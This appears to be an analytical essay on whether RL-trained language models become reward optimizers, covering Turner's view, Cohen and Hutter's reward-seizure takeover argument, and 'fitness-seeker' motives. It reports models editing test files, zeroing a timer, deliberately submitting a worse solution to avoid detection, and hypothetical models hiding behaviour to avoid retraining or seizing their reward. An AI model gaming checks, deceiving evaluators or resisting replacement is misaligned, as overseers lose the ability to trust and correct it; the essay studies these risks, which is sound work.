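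For language models, the objection applies mainly to reward cues. A model that adapts to the output of visible tests could become very good at making those tests pass. Whether it would also optimize for a hidden score depends on whether it treats passing the tests as the goal or uses the results as evidence about that score.

### Evolution as evidence for both sides

Turner's best-known reply to the selection argument is a comparison with evolution. Evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they pass on, including through relatives. Yet people don't generally aim at spreading their genes. So selecting for something doesn't always produce agents that aim at it, though this one example doesn't show how often it does.

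The critic who made the selection argument reads the example differently, arguing that people have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren and that further selection would probably strengthen it. Gwern supports his own objection by noting that evolution doesn't plan, but it produced people who plan how to win at Go. These points don't contradict Turner's, because evolution produced capable planners whose goals overlap with genetic fitness but aren't identical to it.

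For most of human history, nobody could have aimed at genetic fitness because nobody had the concept. Language models have learned about reward from text, so a better comparison is people who have learned about fitness. Many of them know that donating sperm or eggs as often as possible would raise their fitness, but hardly any make that their purpose in life. So understanding what a process selects for does not by itself make someone want it. This supports Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target, even for models that have the concept of reward.

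But people learned about genes long after evolution had shaped their desires, and selection has had only a few generations since then to favour those who acted on the knowledge. A language model reads about reward before it makes millions of graded attempts. The closest human equivalent would be a population that had understood genetics for thousands of generations, in which those who acted on that knowledge left the most descendants. No such population has existed, so the comparison with human evolution can't show what its members would want.

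Evolution also works less directly than a policy gradient, which changes the network that makes the choices. Evolution changes genes, and a brain built from those genes acquires many of its desires during life. Learning within one human lifetime may therefore be the better comparison, and the evidence there is mixed. Turner thinks the best remaining evidence against his view is that some people strongly value the brain's own reward. He suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

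If pleasure were reward, most people would count as reward optimizers when it comes to pizza. Turner doesn't think pleasure is the same as the brain's learning signal, and says he doesn't know how the two are related. The critic doubts that the human case shows much either way, since reinforcement learning is probably only part of how brains work.

### Cheating on a test and raising the number

As language models became better at programming, reports of "reward hacking" multiplied, and people began asking Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He answered that "reward hacking" covers two different things. *Specification gaming* means scoring well with an unintended solution, such as writing out the expected answers to a test suite. *Reward optimization* means trying to raise the reward itself, for example by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the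 largest number the computer can store, or by searching for the input that a reward model scores highest.

Turner argues that nearly everything reported so far is specification gaming, which his essay never ruled out. Ordinary reinforcement explains it well, and would do so even if the model had no information about rewards.

The boundary between reward tampering and specification gaming is less clear in practice than in the definitions. In one reported case, a model that had to make a function run faster instead changed the timer to return zero. This is reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer is only an instrument that the reward function reads, like a camera. The same problem arises when models edit their own test files, since the tests make up most of the grader.

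Turner's definition depends on what a model does when it has a chance to overwrite its score. A model that games specifications whenever it can might still refuse to overwrite its score, or might never consider it. Some researchers doubt that this distinction matters much in practice, because the two kinds of model would behave alike in every other situation.

### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

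Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began to seek it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. But language models know what it is before reinforcement learning starts. In 2022 he had mostly been thinking of robots with buttons, although he noted in the essay that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model.

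He now thinks direct reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. Models have read that clever AIs always chase reward, and may act out the stereotype once they see themselves as clever AIs. They also already have the concept of reward, so reinforcement can strengthen their use of it. Finally, it would probably be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward. One way, he suggests, would be to tell a model to complete tasks to maximise its reward, then train it on the results without that instruction. Højmark and colleagues used much the same method to create their grader-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b.

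He kept the claim that the definition of reward does not make it the target. The policy-gradient formula supports this, because reward appears in it only as a multiplier on a change to the weights. Maximising reward is the purpose of the training procedure, though textbooks often describe it as what the agent does. The policies that training produces often fall short of maximum reward, even on their own training tasks. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became extremely strong at chess without playing perfectly.

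Turner also kept the claim that reward functions don't represent goals. In GRPO, for example, giving a correct answer 1,000 points instead of one doesn't change any update, so the number can't be a measure of how good the answer is. Part of the disagreement is about wording. Some researchers who accept everything Turner says about the mechanism still call reward the objective of the training process, which they distinguish from any objective the policy has. Others worry that his wording understates the importance of reward functions, since changing what gets rewarded is one of the main ways developers influence how a model behaves.

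Finally, he still predicts that reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimizer unless someone tries to make one. Unlike the other two claims, this one can turn out to be false, and he has said what would count against it.

### Two predictions and the evidence so far

Turner's first prediction fails if someone publishes a credible demonstration of a single system that meets three criteria.

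| Criterion | Closest evidence from 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the task done over the task done without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks | The o3 checkpoints follow the grader's supposed preferences on style and honesty | Untested in this form |
| The behaviour comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so | o3's capability training increased reward-seeking | Met for reward-seeking, not shown for reward optimization |
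| It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it | Redwood's models learned to edit test files | Arguably met |

No system has met all three, so the prediction stands.

Several results seem to pass the 70% mark, but they don't test whether the model would give up the task to satisfy the grader. When Højmark and colleagues stated conflicting style preferences in the user's message, the late o3 checkpoint favoured the grader's preference over users' by 69 points and over that of OpenAI's leadership by 48. A gap of $g$ points means the model used the grader's preferred style in $(100+g)/2$ percent of its answers, or about 85% and 74% here. But a program can work equally well with either kind of quotation mark, so the model could follow the grader's preference and still do the task.

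The promise experiment comes closer. When the model believed that the grader rewards completing the task, pursuing the task and pursuing reward called for the same behaviour. But when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of attempts, giving up completion of the task for what it thought earned reward.

That looks like Turner's choice, but the early checkpoint made the same choice 76% of the time, and its behaviour depended far less on what it believed about the grader. A model can keep a promise because it is honest, so a high rate in this condition isn't enough to identify a reward optimizer. The experiment also covers only one kind of task, while Turner requires a varied set.

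The best match is the task in which the user asks for an even number and the prompt mentions a grader that rewards odd ones, because the model can't satisfy both. Across the whole set of reward-seeking tests that includes this task, the checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in about 40% of transcripts. Most of those tests didn't pose so clear a choice, so this average doesn't show how often the models would choose reward over the task when they couldn't do both.

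By the second criterion, the o3 run is good evidence that ordinary training can increase reward-seeking, because the documents added afterwards contained no examples of a model obeying its grader. The grader-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b learned from such examples, so it would not count.

The third criterion depends on what counts as influencing the signal. The o3 checkpoints often searched for grading scripts and read them, but reading a script doesn't change the score it gives. Redwood's models did change the files that determined whether they passed, but their training had rewarded this, so they may have learned it as a habit, as another model learns to special-case tests. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, which Turner cites as support, researchers gradually led Claude through easier forms of cheating towards rewriting its own reward function, which it did in well under 1% of trials.

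Deceiving the process that assigns the reward also counts. Højmark and colleagues mention an incident from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was certainly trying to deceive an evaluator, but it accepted a lower score to avoid suspicion, so this is not a clear case of pursuing the highest score.

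Meeting the criteria would not establish the model's motive. Turner lists four possible explanations for why a model might say it should do something to get higher reward. It might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in the text it has read, wanting reward as a means to something else, or wanting it for its own sake. The document experiments make loose talk an unlikely explanation for o3, because its actions changed when its beliefs about the grader did. The experiments can't distinguish between the other three explanations. A model acting out a stereotype of a reward-chasing AI would change its behaviour in the same way.

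Turner's second prediction concerns the stereotype of AIs behaving badly. It fails only if the first prediction fails and there is also good evidence that the behaviour didn't come from stories about AI. He would accept any of three kinds of evidence: the same result in a model that had never read about AI, a result that persists after the stereotype is reliably removed, or a credible analysis that traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

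Nobody has yet demonstrated reward optimization, so there is no result to repeat under those conditions. Tice and colleagues trained a model on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which could be a starting point, but they did not give it reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. With that training, the model might learn to pass its tests without connecting them to a reward. If it did choose a higher score over finishing the task, self-fulfilling stereotypes would be a poor explanation, and the result would be strong evidence against Turner's original account of how motives form.

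## Whether the argument that agents would seize their reward applies to such a policy

Turner's predictions concern what ordinary training produces. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, concludes that a far more capable agent would take control of whatever delivers its reward, and that people would probably not survive this. The agent in that paper learns from the rewards it observes, so the argument needs changes before it can apply to a policy trained with GRPO, which observes none.

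### The box and the camera

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in their Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent must learn from experience which actions raise the reward.

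Two hypotheses explain everything the agent has seen so far. Its reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera sees. To find out which, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. In terms of Bayes' rule, its odds after $n$ rewards are

$$\frac{P(\text{box}\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(\text{camera}\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}=\frac{P(\text{box})}{P(\text{camera})}\times\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(r_t\mid\text{box})}{P(r_t\mid\text{camera})}.$$

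While the camera has a clear view of the box, both hypotheses predict the same reward, so every factor in the product equals 1 and even a million rewards leave the odds unchanged. If the box shows 0.8 and the agent holds a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.8, but the agent receives 1. The odds of the box hypothesis then fall to zero.

From then on, the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or from people who might interfere. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would win.

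Cohen lists the argument's six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He applies them only to AI that could take over the world if it tried.

| Assumption | Does it rely on observed rewards? |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about where reward comes from at least as well as a person would | Yes, it checks them against past rewards |
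| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Yes, the information it seeks is a future reward |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis | No |
| 4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply | Yes, its reward tells it the result |
| 5. An agent with enough possible actions could probably seize control | No |
| 6. An advanced agent would beat people in a contest for control | No |

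The third assumption can fail for a narrow system. Cohen's example is an agent that has only ever played chess. It might never consider a hypothesis involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler.

The value of a test also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, honest work earns 0.8 per step, and running a test loses one unit of reward. If the camera hypothesis is true, knowing this adds 0.2 to the reward at every later step. Over $T$ steps, the expected gain is $0.01\times0.2\times T$, which exceeds the loss only if $T$ is greater than 500. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen therefore recommends agents that care only about the near future as one possible safeguard.

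### Taking the observations away

For a policy that never observes its reward, the product in the formula has no factors. The policy could hold the paper in front of the camera, but it would not observe the resulting reward, so its odds would still depend only on its other sources of information.

In an appendix to the essay, Cohen considers an agent that has stopped seeing its reward, knows this, and still maximises the reward it expects to get. This agent cannot test which of its two hypotheses is true. Cohen concedes that the original argument also needed to assume that a test is possible, but adds that the fourth assumption technically covers this if an impossible test has an infinite cost.

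Losing the test does not remove the reason to intervene, because the agent can hedge. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box hypothesis, and $b$ the number the box will show. If the agent leaves the camera alone, it expects a reward of $b$ under either hypothesis. If it covers the camera with a 1 and otherwise works as before, it expects

$$p\,b+(1-p)\times 1.$$

Covering the camera raises the expected reward by $(1-p)(1-b)$, which is positive unless the agent is certain of the box hypothesis or the box already shows 1. With $p=0.9$ and $b=0.8$, the expected reward rises from 0.80 to 0.82. The agent would cover the camera even if doing so made the world slightly worse, as long as the box still showed more than about 0.78.

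After intervening, the hedging agent still has a reason to raise the box's number, whereas an agent that has run the test no longer cares about the box. Cohen expects a sufficiently capable hedging agent to put vast resources into both protecting the paper and improving the world. He therefore thinks that hiding the reward might make an otherwise dangerous agent safe, although the agent could no longer refine its understanding of its goal.

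That hope depends on the magic box, which by definition reports how good the world is. A real grader for programming tasks measures something much narrower. An agent unsure whether its reward comes from working programs or from a stored score would write working programs and also protect the score, but neither is the same as making the world good.

Cohen's agent also differs from a language model because it saw rewards earlier in its life and is designed to maximise expected reward. The hedging calculation relies on that aim. A policy that aims only to write working programs gains nothing from an extra 0.02 of expected reward, however uncertain it is about the grader.

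An agent can coherently pursue a reward that it never receives. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* replaces the hidden reward with a visible one, which is the hidden reward's expected value given the agent's observations. Maximising this estimate gives the same expected utility as maximising the hidden reward. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the agent's beliefs about how the reward works. The theory also assumes that the agent pursues reward.

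### What could replace the missing observations

Text is the most obvious way for a policy to learn about its reward without observing it. A language model can read in a textbook that its reward is whatever number the grader returns, so it doesn't need to discover this through an experiment such as covering a camera. Cohen expects many advanced agents to build on pretrained models of the world. Unlike a chess-playing agent, these agents could easily represent the physical process that produces their reward.

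Text is a better source than an experiment on this general point, because the claim holds for every policy gradient. Text is less reliable on the details an agent would need to interfere with its reward, such as which computer stores the score or whether anyone will score the current episode. A policy that never observes its reward might tamper with the wrong file and never detect the mistake.

Reward cues in the context could replace some of that feedback. When the hosts of Hear This Idea put Ringer's objection to Cohen, he answered that a reward is any observation, whatever it is called, that an agent's algorithm treats as evidence about its goal. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each, has to learn what counts as success from something like the score. A chat assistant could treat a user's "perfect, that's great" the same way, and if it pursued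 those words, it might try to control what its microphone picks up.

This reply works if the cue is itself the goal. If the cue is only evidence about a hidden reward, tampering with it makes it useless as evidence. In the earlier example, passing the visible tests raised the probability that a program was correct from 50% to 83%. If the model edits those tests so that every program passes, a pass leaves the probability at 50%. The model would have no reason to edit the tests for the sake of a hidden score unless it believed that the grader would run the edited versions.

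Cohen also argues that an agent could hardly earn far more reward than any person without trying to. He allows that a narrow system might do so, but not one that must work out what success means in new situations. He thinks an agent that never sees its reward during deployment will be of limited value in some settings. For example, the coin-game agent couldn't discover that running to the end of the level no longer earned reward. This is a reason to expect developers to give future agents more feedback, but it doesn't show that a policy without feedback already pursues reward.

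### The training procedure as the agent

The training code has the reward history that is missing from the policy's context, so the argument might seem to apply to the whole training procedure, of which the policy is one part.

This larger system can reach the same result as the camera experiment without representing either hypothesis. Suppose that in a group of sixteen attempts, fifteen leave the camera alone and score 0.8, while one happens to cover it with the number 1 and scores 1. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +3.87 and the others −0.26. Covering the camera becomes more likely, and further training can make the policy do it regularly.

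*The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to modify the tests for programming tasks. The grader checked only how many tests passed, and the rate of attempted cheating rose to nearly 80%. Training with a grader that penalised test manipulation produced a policy that didn't cheat. Reinforcement alone can therefore lead a policy to interfere with its grader, even if the policy has no belief about reward.

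But the training procedure does not meet Cohen's first two assumptions. The update rule forms no hypotheses and makes no plans. It changes the weights according to rewards already received, so it can't reinforce a takeover that the policy has never carried out. The policy can plan, but it doesn't observe the rewards. Together, they discover small exploits by trial and error, which is a real problem for developers, but they don't foresee the benefit of seizing power and do so on the first attempt.

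Training could also produce a policy that plans for reward. That policy would itself have to meet the argument's assumptions, using beliefs it formed from text or cues. It would still have no access to the log file, even if we called the whole training procedure an agent.

### What a policy could mean by getting reward

If a policy never observes its reward, a goal of "getting reward" could refer to several things. These coincide during ordinary training but give the policy different reasons to interfere.

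| Goal | Reason to interfere with the grader | Time span |
|---|---|---|
| A high number in the computer | Overwriting the number would achieve the goal | The episode, or longer if the number must stay high |
| The grader's approval | Misleading the grader might help, but altering the record would not | Until the grader has judged the answer |
| Reinforcement of its behaviour | Changing whatever determines the update would help | Until the weight update |
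| Influence over how the deployed model behaves | Interference helps if it keeps the present behaviour in use | Through deployment |

Alex Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026) distinguishes several of these goals. A *fitness-seeker* wants the success that training selects for, or something causally close to it. One kind, the usual reward-seeker, wants a high reward for the current episode. Another wants each of its actions reinforced, and a third wants to be the system deployed after training.

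Even "a high number" is ambiguous, because the number in the log could differ from the reward used in the training update. Mallen imagines a model that finds a bug allowing it to overwrite only the reward used in the update. A model that cares about that reward will exploit the bug, even if the tests fail and the log shows a low score, but a model that cares about the log would have no reason to.

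Approval can also be independent of any stored number. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from April 2026, compares wanting such approval to a student's wish for good grades. If a teacher records the wrong grade, the student can still take pride in work that met the teacher's standards. The paper proposes deliberately giving models such a motive, so that flawed training rewards strengthen it instead of a more dangerous one.

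In ordinary use, developers would then promise the model the maximum score for any safe behavior. If the model believed them, it would have no reason to cheat for a higher score. A model that never observes its reward can't check whether the developers keep this promise, so the proposal also requires training the model to trust such promises. The proposal wouldn't stop habitual cheating, such as ending a program early to avoid failing its tests.

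In GRPO, an attempt can get a high reward without being reinforced. When all four attempts at a question score 1, training reinforces none of them. If the model in one attempt could sabotage the other three so that they scored 0, that attempt's reward would still be 1, but its advantage would rise from 0 to +1.73. A model that wanted only a high reward would gain nothing from the sabotage. Mallen lists models that want to outscore other attempts as a further kind of fitness-seeker.

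Developers could distinguish some of these goals by offering a model control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated system, and telling it truthfully what they were doing. In theory, a model that wants reward on the current episode would set its reward to the maximum, even if it expected the developers to retrain it afterwards, while a model that wants influence after deployment would decline, to avoid being caught. But the model might suspect a trick, and training it on such tests could teach it to distrust them.

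### How long an episode lasts

The period over which a model pursues reward matters as much as what counts as reward for it. Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which needn't correspond to one conversation. If developers separately reward a model for admitting its mistakes, the admission is a different episode from the work. Many conversations could also share one reward.

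A model that pursues reward only for a short task would gain little from a takeover, because a grader will score the task long before the takeover could be completed. If the model treats its entire deployment as one episode, seizing control could become useful. A policy never sees when a grader assigns its reward, so it can only estimate when the episode ends, and its estimate could be too early or too late.

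A model whose goal is to have each action reinforced has an even shorter time horizon. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, so this model behaves like one whose goal is reward for the episode. However, seizing control in one action would be nearly impossible, especially if an action is a single token. The model could still do it over several actions if, once it controlled the reward, it rewarded the earlier actions that had helped.

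An agent that observes its rewards might notice that they had stopped when training ended, but a language model can't, because it never observes them. Mallen expects that some reward-seekers would always act as if they were in training, while others would follow their remaining motives more when they thought they weren't. The difference could therefore matter a great deal after deployment, even if both kinds had identical training records.

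Lasting influence is the most worrying goal in Mallen's account. A model with this goal would give up reward to avoid being replaced, and it would hide any behaviour that might make developers retrain it. Once it had enough power, nobody could replace it. Developers might select for this goal by repeatedly removing models that openly sought reward.

These are idealised types, and real models probably have a mixture of motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) describes the unintended behaviour of current models as somewhat incoherent, though increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. Even a weak long-term motive could matter, because a model motivated mostly by reward for the current task has little reason to resist a plan that doesn't reduce that reward.

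### The conditions for seizing the reward

The argument applies only if a policy has a belief about how reward is produced, a motive that refers to reward, and a stake in something beyond its current output. The policy also needs the abilities in Cohen's fifth and sixth assumptions.

Language models can already meet the first condition through text and cues. The document experiments with o3 are evidence for a version of the second, since the late checkpoint's behaviour followed what it believed the grader wanted. The experiments don't show whether the checkpoint's goal was a stored number, approval or reinforcement, and only some of these goals would give it a reason to control the grader.

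Evidence for the third condition is much weaker. An agent could edit a test file, or break a promise in order to finish one programming task, while caring only about the present episode. Neither action shows that it has the longer-term concern needed to defend a grader against people for years. Setting a time limit may not rule out that concern. Cohen warns that an agent rewarded only until a clock runs out could try to stop the clock, so the limit has to be short compared with the time needed to do that.

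An AI could also want to control its reward as a means to something else. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want to control the reward button to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. An AI with long-term aims of its own would thus have a motive involving reward and a stake in what happens beyond its current output, even if it didn't value reward for its own sake.

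An agent can meet the first condition by observing its reward, but this does not meet the other two. The recurrent network that Duan and colleagues trained received its reward as an input at every step and used it to choose better actions, but this input gave the network no reason to protect the computer that produced the reward.
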